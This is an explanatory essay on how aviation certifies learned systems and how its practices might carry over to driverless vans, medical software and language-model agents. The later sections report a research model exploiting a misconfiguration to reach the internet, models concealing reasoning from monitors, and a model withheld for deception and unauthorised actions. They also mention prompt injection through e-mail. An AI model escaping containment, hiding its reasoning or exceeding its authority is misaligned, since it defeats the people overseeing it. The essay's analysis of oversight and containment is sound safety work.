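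Following the W-shaped process, developers write requirements for the constituent, manage the data, design and train the model, and check the results. Before they move on to DO-178C, they must confirm that the model will perform as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training. Valot and colleagues' bit-by-bit comparison for the helicopter network is one way to do this. The ordinary safety assessment and the ordinary software and hardware standards still apply.

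The first edition covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems, but only for supervised learning that finishes before use. It leaves out information security and human factors. Developers can't use the standard if the safety assessment assigns level A or B. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels.

According to one slide, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. A network that is wrong on 2% of images could be correct in that sense, but pilots and passengers would probably not understand the word that way.

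SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The delay affects Europe more because EASA wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking. EASA has also said it will recognise the standard only if it keeps covering air traffic systems as well as aircraft. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process and doesn't cover the finished model enough. If either authority adopts the standard with major changes, a company that sells in both markets may have to do some of the work twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that this duplication could keep networks out of aircraft altogether, and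 they recommend that the authorities review some early projects together and accept each other's findings.

### What is flying now

Approvals have come more slowly than the industry hoped. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025. When EASA summarised its AI work for the Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules but no approved component. It said developers were still exploring AI assistance for pilots and air traffic controllers.

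The proposals under discussion mostly leave decisions to people. In September 2026, EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries to a competition for AI systems. One finalist, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information and compare options in the cockpit, and the company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Waller's list of possible uses also includes using cameras to find other aircraft and to land, and avoiding obstacles on a drone's delivery pad. A mistake in any of those could be much more serious than a poor choice of altitude.

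Much of the automation in today's aircraft uses no machine learning. Ordinary autopilots and the fly-by-wire computers on Airbus airliners follow rules that engineers wrote. Auto GCAS takes control of an F-16 without the pilot's permission. These systems show how much authority people will give a machine when there is good evidence that it works. But their safety records are evidence about conventional software, so an applicant can't use them to support a neural network.

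### Watching for drift

A frozen network, like a conventional program, does the same thing every year, but its accuracy depends on how closely the world resembles its training data. That resemblance can weaken when an airport replaces its runway lights or a new operator flies mostly at dusk. Engineers call this drift. EASA expects authorities to ask how an operator will detect drift, falling performance, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

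The obvious method is to count failures. Suppose a fleet of freighters makes 3,000 landings a month, and the runway network misplaces the runway on one approach in 10,000. Another position source catches the mistake. The fleet would average 0.3 such failures a month. If new lights raise the rate to one in 1,000, the average rises to three. An alarm that sounds after three failures in a calendar month would go off in about 0.4% of normal months, and would have about a 58% chance of catching the change in its first full month.

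This works because the failures are fairly common and something else detects them. It doesn't work for the failures that matter most, which are rare, dangerous and undetected. Even if their rate rose from one in 10 million landings to one in a million, the first one in the fleet would take an average of about 28 years to occur.

Engineers therefore also have to monitor the inputs. If 2% of the test images showed the new lights and 30% of this month's approaches do, the old test results no longer describe the network's error rate in service, even if the network has not failed yet. Checking that each input is within the operational design domain would miss this change, because every image may still be within the domain when the proportions have changed. An operator can restrict flights until engineers have tested the network on enough approaches with the new lights.

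### Retraining and replacing the network

The natural remedy for drift is to retrain the network with new data. EASA's published summary mentions model updates and change management but doesn't say outright that a retrained network is a design change. It almost certainly is one, because EASA wants the approved network to be a fixed version that developers keep under strict control, and retraining produces a different version. Even moving the same network to a different computer requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

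A better average score is not enough to justify the change. Suppose the old network was wrong on 200 of 10,000 test images and the retrained one is wrong on 150. Retraining might have corrected 50 mistakes and introduced none, or it might have corrected 110 and introduced 60, all on snowy runways that the old network handled well. To find out, the developers have to compare the two versions image by image and condition by condition.

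They also need fresh test data, because repeated attempts at the same test set would weaken the statistical guarantee. If they keep the weights in a separate file, as the helicopter team did, they don't have to review the program again, but they still have to repeat the learning assurance.

If an update causes trouble, the freighter's operator should be able to go back to the previous network, as airlines went back to older software after the A320 recall. To do so, the operator needs to keep the old weights and a record of the conditions under which they were acceptable. Going back may also be unsafe if the lights at half the airports have changed since that record was made.

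### Recording what the network saw

EASA asks for data recording to monitor whether people are using the system safely, keep the safety assessment up to date, and investigate accidents. For the runway network, investigators would need the image, the network's output, the version of the weights, and a record of what the monitor did.

An uncompressed colour frame of one million pixels takes up about 3 megabytes, so recording ten frames a second would produce about 108 gigabytes per flight hour. The freighter could instead keep a rolling record and save only the 30 seconds around each unusual event, at 900 megabytes each. But someone has to define "unusual", and an error that no other system noticed would not trigger a recording. Saving every landing, or at least a random sample of them, would be sensible.

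One advantage of a frozen network is that investigators can run it again and get the same answer, if they have the exact image and weights and their computer does the arithmetic in the same way. They can then darken the sky or remove a shadow in the image to see what changes the answer. Compressing the images would save space but could alter the pixels enough to change the answer.

Re-running the network shows what it does but may not explain why. EASA separates the explanation engineers and investigators need from the one a pilot needs during a flight. For a vision network, engineers might use a heatmap that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. Where developers can't get a full explanation, EASA expects them to add other safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

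### No learning in flight

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and will begin by approving only the first kind. EASA's earlier guidance and the draft joint standard contain the same restriction. All the evidence for a network, from its test results to any proofs, applies to one set of weights. If the network adjusted its weights during a flight, the aircraft would land with an untested network. In a fleet of 50 freighters, each aircraft would soon have its own version, and a fault that investigators found in one might not exist in the others.

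EASA's new guidance on reinforcement learning does not by itself change this. Developers can let a network learn by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it before it goes into an aircraft. An operator who wants the freighters to benefit from experience can likewise retrain the network on the ground, using recordings from real flights, and then apply for approval of the new version.

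## Applying the practice to cars, medicine and general-purpose AI

Suppose that a driverless van collects the cargo when the freighter lands. In the operator's office, a general-purpose language model reads customers' e-mails, books cargo and pays invoices. It is an agent, meaning that it acts through software tools as well as writing replies. A nearby hospital uses a learned program to look for signs of stroke in brain scans. An aviation authority does not regulate any of these systems, but their developers could adopt many of aviation's practices.

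| Part of aviation's practice | Driverless van | Stroke software | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined operating conditions | Yes: roads, speeds, weather | Yes: patients, scanners | Only for narrow tasks |
| Hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | Tool by tool |
| Assurance levels | Yes | Yes | No accepted scale |
| Separation of critical functions | Partly | Partly | Yes, through permissions |
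| Independent approval | Depends on the country | Yes | Generally no |
| Accident investigation | Partly | Partly | Mostly by the developer |

Operating conditions are harder to define for the agent than for the van. The van's developers can list its streets and keep it parked when it snows, but an e-mail can contain anything, including instructions planted by a criminal. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually limit their argument to stated conditions and intended use, and leave out adversarial use. But an agent that reads strangers' e-mails faces adversarial use as part of its normal operation.

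Hazard analysis starts from a list of functions. A general-purpose model doesn't have one, but its tools have functions, and engineers can identify the worst use of each tool. A tool that searches a price list can do little damage, while a tool that pays invoices could empty the company's account. A conventional program could refuse any payment that takes the day's total above £2,000, which limits the loss from payments to £2,000 a day however badly the model behaves. Of the six parts, separation probably carries over best, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

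Carmakers' functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, already has four assurance levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a person could control it. With no driver, people can do little to control a failure, so some functions need a stricter level in a driverless van than in an ordinary one. There is no agreed equivalent for language models, or agreement on what extra work its top level would require.

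### What UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS ask for

Aviation applicants mostly show that they met a standard's objectives. Developers of driverless cars more often write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case covers a system only in a given context.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for such safety cases. Developers must break the claim that the vehicle is safe into smaller claims and support each one with evidence, but the standard doesn't prescribe a design, a test or a number of miles to drive. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. This helps with part of what made the Nimrod's safety case worthless, because a team can't leave out a listed subject just because it hadn't thought of it. Someone independent must also assess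 the case.

UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the safety case's claims after launch. If one claim is that the van detects 99.9% of pedestrians by the time they are 40 metres away, the developers have to measure the detection rate in service, and a lower figure counts against the case even if the van has hit nobody. However, UL 4600 leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can both comply while aiming for very different accident rates.

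ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI inside a road vehicle. It adds to ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken wire, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards in a vehicle that works as designed, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the data sets, analyse the component's possible errors, and assemble an argument that it meets its requirements. They must also plan how to monitor the component on the road. Much of this resembles EASA's W-shaped process.

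AMLAS, a free method from the University of York, gives more detail on the argument itself. For the van's pedestrian detector, its six stages would look like this:

1. **Scope:** state what the detector does, where the van drives, and which vehicle-level safety requirements the detector has to support.
2. **Requirements:** turn those into requirements on the detector's performance and robustness.
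3. **Data:** specify the images needed, and show that the collected ones are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning:** train the model and justify the choices made.
5. **Verification:** check it against the requirements with data the training team did not use.
6. **Deployment:** install it in the van, test it there, and plan for its errors.

Each stage comes with a template for the argument, so the developers build the safety case as they go. The second stage needs some arithmetic. Suppose the van drives at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 5 metres while reacting and 10 while braking. If the software waits for half a second of consistent detections before acting on them, the van travels another 5 metres. The detector must therefore find every pedestrian on the crossing by the time the van is 20 metres away, and an average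 accuracy over all distances would be the wrong requirement.

AMLAS takes the vehicle-level requirements as given, much as DO-178C does. If nobody considered a child running out between parked cars when writing those requirements, a developer can successfully complete all six AMLAS stages and still leave that child unprotected.

### What a large fleet can measure

Driverless cars have an advantage over airliners because the human record they must beat is fairly poor. In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that, consistent with the 3/T rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

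At an average of 25 miles per hour, that rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. The test takes 11 million hours instead of 3 billion. A fleet of 3,000 vans that each drove 100 miles a day would finish in about two and a half years. Less serious crashes are more common, so a fleet can gather evidence about them sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025) at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and reported that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

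Waymo employees wrote the study, but its data are better than anything a developer of aircraft networks can collect. The data still cover only particular cities and a series of software versions. An average is also a poor measure of unusual hazards, because a fleet can beat human drivers overall while making a mistake that few of them would make. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, which children may be about to walk around.

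Hospitals can also learn from experience how often the software is wrong. Doctors often find out within days whether a patient had a stroke, which reveals the software's errors, and a large group of hospitals may scan many thousands of patients a year. That is enough to measure an error rate of a few per cent, though not one in a billion, which nobody expects of doctors either.

### Model changes that the regulator agrees in advance

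A retrained network in an aircraft almost certainly needs another approval. Since December 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices get planned changes approved in advance. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan together with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new application.

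The FDA expects a plan to have three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol for making those changes, covering new data, retraining, tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together. The changes must not alter the device's intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

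For the stroke software, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes. With 1,000 fresh test scans of stroke patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided margin of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the new version would have to detect about 94% of strokes in the test to support the 90% claim. The plan should also set a pass mark for each type of scanner and group of patients.

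Plans like this would suit some aviation networks. For example, the freighter's makers could agree in advance how to retrain the runway network when airports install new lights. But the FDA's arrangement relies on test results, which can't show that a system meets a catastrophic-failure target, so the freighter's monitor and backup would have to stay the same.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

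These methods all accept a measured rate of error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes something closer to a proof for AI in general. Its authors include Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier described the inputs to a proof tool in similar terms. The proposal has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
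- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A guarantee can be written as "system S has property P under assumptions A", where P is the specification and the world model supplies most of A. The certificate may be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues place each component on a scale of strength, so a developer can start with a weak version and improve it.

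This could work for the office agent. Its world model could describe the company's bank accounts and the rules of its payment system. The specification could require that money goes only to approved suppliers, that nobody receives the same payment twice, and that the day's total stays under £2,000. Before the agent's payment program could run, a verifier would have to prove that it met all three requirements. The verifier would examine only this short program, so the size limits that prevent proofs about large networks wouldn't matter.

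Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up. In its original design, a capable AI system helps experts build the world model, then produces a narrow controller together with a proof. A "gatekeeper" checks the proof and monitors the controller in service, ready to switch to a backup. Proposed uses include running electricity grids and supply chains. ARIA's early grants went largely to researchers developing the mathematical languages that people and machines would use to write the models. This is sensible preparatory work. A convincing result would need a working controller, a model that outsiders had compared with the real grid, and a bound that held in operation.

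### The objection that the world will not fit in the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols. Applying a proof to the physical world requires an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions. For example, to prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes anything dangerous, engineers would need to predict what any sequence could do inside a human body, and biologists are far from being able to do that. He also points out that anyone can check a proof that comes with a machine, but they still have to inspect the machine to know that the proof describes it.

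"Harm" is difficult to write down even with a perfect model. For example, the agent might send a truthful e-mail that ruins a colleague's reputation. Long adds the problem of deciding where the system ends. Engineers may draw its boundary so tightly that they ignore risks for which they are responsible, or so widely that they have to answer for things they can't control. It is hard to say which results belong to the system when an agent can write programs and contact other agents.

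Supporters can reasonably reply that the proof can be restricted to narrow tasks, such as the payment rules, where the unacceptable outcomes fit in a short list. They can also use a conservative model, as Jeannin and colleagues did by assuming the slowest permitted climb. This would not work for e-mail, because a model that allowed for everything a reader might do would rule out sending any message.

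The third reply is to prove a property of the interface between the AI and the world. A recent incident shows how valuable that could be. CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that an internal OpenAI research model exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access. The rule that no message may leave the computers except to a listed address is easy to state without referring to harm. Engineers could prove that a network configuration enforces this rule without knowing anything about the language model. They would still have to test the proof's assumptions that the hardware works as configured and that they had included every route out of the computers. Like the seL4 compartment on DARPA's helicopter, the proof would not prevent damage through a channel that the agent has permission to use.

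Dickson is right about the DNA machine and about most of what people mean by harm. His argument is much weaker against interface proofs, which people have already written for real systems. But those proofs fall far short of guaranteeing that an AI system is safe.

### Specifications that expire

Zietsman accepts that nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to requirements, and proposes instead to apply aviation's discipline to the documents that instruct an AI system. These include the system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and the AGENTS.md file that tells a coding agent how to work on a project. He says each document should link its rules to a way of checking them, define what counts as adequate evidence, and state when it stops being valid.

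The third requirement comes from DO-330, under which a qualified tool keeps its status in a new setting only if the applicant shows that the setting is equivalent. A changed tool needs an analysis of which evidence still holds. By analogy, the office agent's instructions might expire when the company switches to another model, adds a payment tool or starts trading in a new currency. Writing down such conditions would take almost no effort, yet in a sample of 34 such documents, Zietsman found none with an expiry condition.

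Zietsman's broader statistics are less convincing. The share of documents scoring below half marks rose from 37% on a scale with five criteria to 94% on a scale with seven. One of the two added criteria was the expiry date, on which every document scored zero, so a document needed 3.5 of the remaining six points to reach half marks. Zietsman designed the scale himself and used language models as the raters, which he admits is circular. He has no data on whether low-scoring documents lead to more failures.

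If the rules are missing in aviation, they could still exist in less rigorous sectors, though Zietsman writes that their absence there "follows with certainty". Even he describes the FDA's change plans as the closest any regulator has come to an expiry condition. More importantly, a complete requirement makes an aircraft safer because developers then show that the code meets it, whereas an AI agent may ignore a perfect instruction. Zietsman concedes this and claims only that a stated expiry condition gives people a reason to review the system, which is a sound claim.

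### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl want regulators to set numerical limits on failure, as aviation does. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers. The developer would then test the system by sampling, without needing to see inside it, and get a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's maximum. Separating these two jobs is a good idea because a developer who sets the target after seeing the results can always choose one the system meets.

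The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. For each image of a pedestrian, a tool called RoMA adds random disturbances, such as glare or scratches, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, RoMA uses it to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a mistake. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The paper reports no measurements from a real braking system.

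The arithmetic does not work at that target. To get a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the required number of images is

*n* = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Fitting a bell curve to a smaller sample doesn't solve the problem. On a normal curve, one case in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples provide almost no information about the curve's shape that far out. Levy and Perl cite a study in which RoMA's estimates for small ACAS Xu networks came within 1% of the exact figures, but an error of 1% is 10 million times the one-in-a-billion target.

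The sampling is also flawed because gRoMA uses only images that the network classified correctly before they were disturbed. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in clear, undisturbed images, the calculation leaves out those pedestrians, and the car could still receive an excellent certificate.

Aviation is an odd precedent for this scheme, because its 10⁻⁹ calculation excludes software and the safety record that Levy and Perl cite came from a different method.

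Their scheme makes more sense with modest targets. Suppose a regulator required that an AI system give forbidden help in fewer than 1% of requests of a stated kind. If the measured rate were 0.5%, about 92,000 independent samples would support the claim with 99% confidence, and a developer could run that many. Levy and Perl mention research in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time, so even a 1% limit would be useful. The limit would cover only the kinds of request in the sample, though, and someone trying to defeat the system would look for others.

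### OpenAI's safety cases and an aviation approval

Companies that develop the most capable AI models have also turned to safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has been writing "sketches" of the arguments and evidence it would expect for particular safety methods, which could be used as parts of full cases.

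On 28 September 2026, after a series of incidents with its agents, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI does not demand a complete one before every run. The company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

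The guidelines cover training but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Under the guidelines, developers should review training tasks so that they don't reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises when someone is testing it. They should attack their own sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which models train, to find ways out. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically, and records of agents' actions should be impossible to alter.

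Much of this resembles run-time assurance, with the pause as the backup. Stopping a training run, like stopping a taxiing aircraft, is nearly always possible and usually safe, but a pause can't recall a message that has already been sent. Monitoring is also harder here than on the freighter, because training can teach a model to conceal its reasoning from the program that reads it. OpenAI therefore wants automated graders to have no access to that reasoning, so that training does not reward a model for disguising it.

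An aviation approval also applies to a fixed design. A training run changes the model at every step, so its safety case has to cover versions that don't exist yet. Past tests of the model are weak evidence about those versions, which is a good reason to rely more on containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies more on containment during training and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

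The biggest difference from aviation is who gives approval. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the approvers in the September guidelines as the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. By November, OpenAI also described an internal advisory group that may review decisions and a board committee that oversees them. All of them belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. The FAA also lets approved company engineers do much of its checking, but they act on the FAA's behalf, and an aircraft can't enter service without the FAA's consent.

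OpenAI has not asked for an equivalent authority. It proposed international technical standards in September, but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), it did not intend them as a system of licences, compulsory pre-release checks or model approval. Governments would decide whether to make them law. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027. Such a body could do for AI what RTCA does for flight software, but RTCA's documents have force because applicants must satisfy the FAA.

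Outside checks have already been useful. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Later that month, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, as CNA notes. An aviation authority would expect findings like these before giving approval.

OpenAI's guidelines include investigations and public reports after incidents. thezvi would also count as an incident any attempt by a model to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. His view has support from aviation, where investigators learned about the Airbus A330's faulty handling of sensor spikes from a flight that landed with everyone alive.

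In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that better approvers would be enough. He criticises a stricter scheme than OpenAI's, one that lets outside auditors halt a company's development. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on ad hoc judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. He also objects that blocking deployment may come too late and does not address dangers such as the theft of a company's research.

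The history of the Nimrod supports his fear, but aviation suggests a partial answer. EASA at first refused neural networks at levels A and B instead of accepting the best argument on offer. A safety case is much less likely to become a formality if the auditor refuses by default and the company cannot proceed until it has persuaded the auditor. OpenAI has shown that it can refuse its own models, since it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception and more actions beyond what users had authorised. But the company made that decision itself, and no outside body could have required it.
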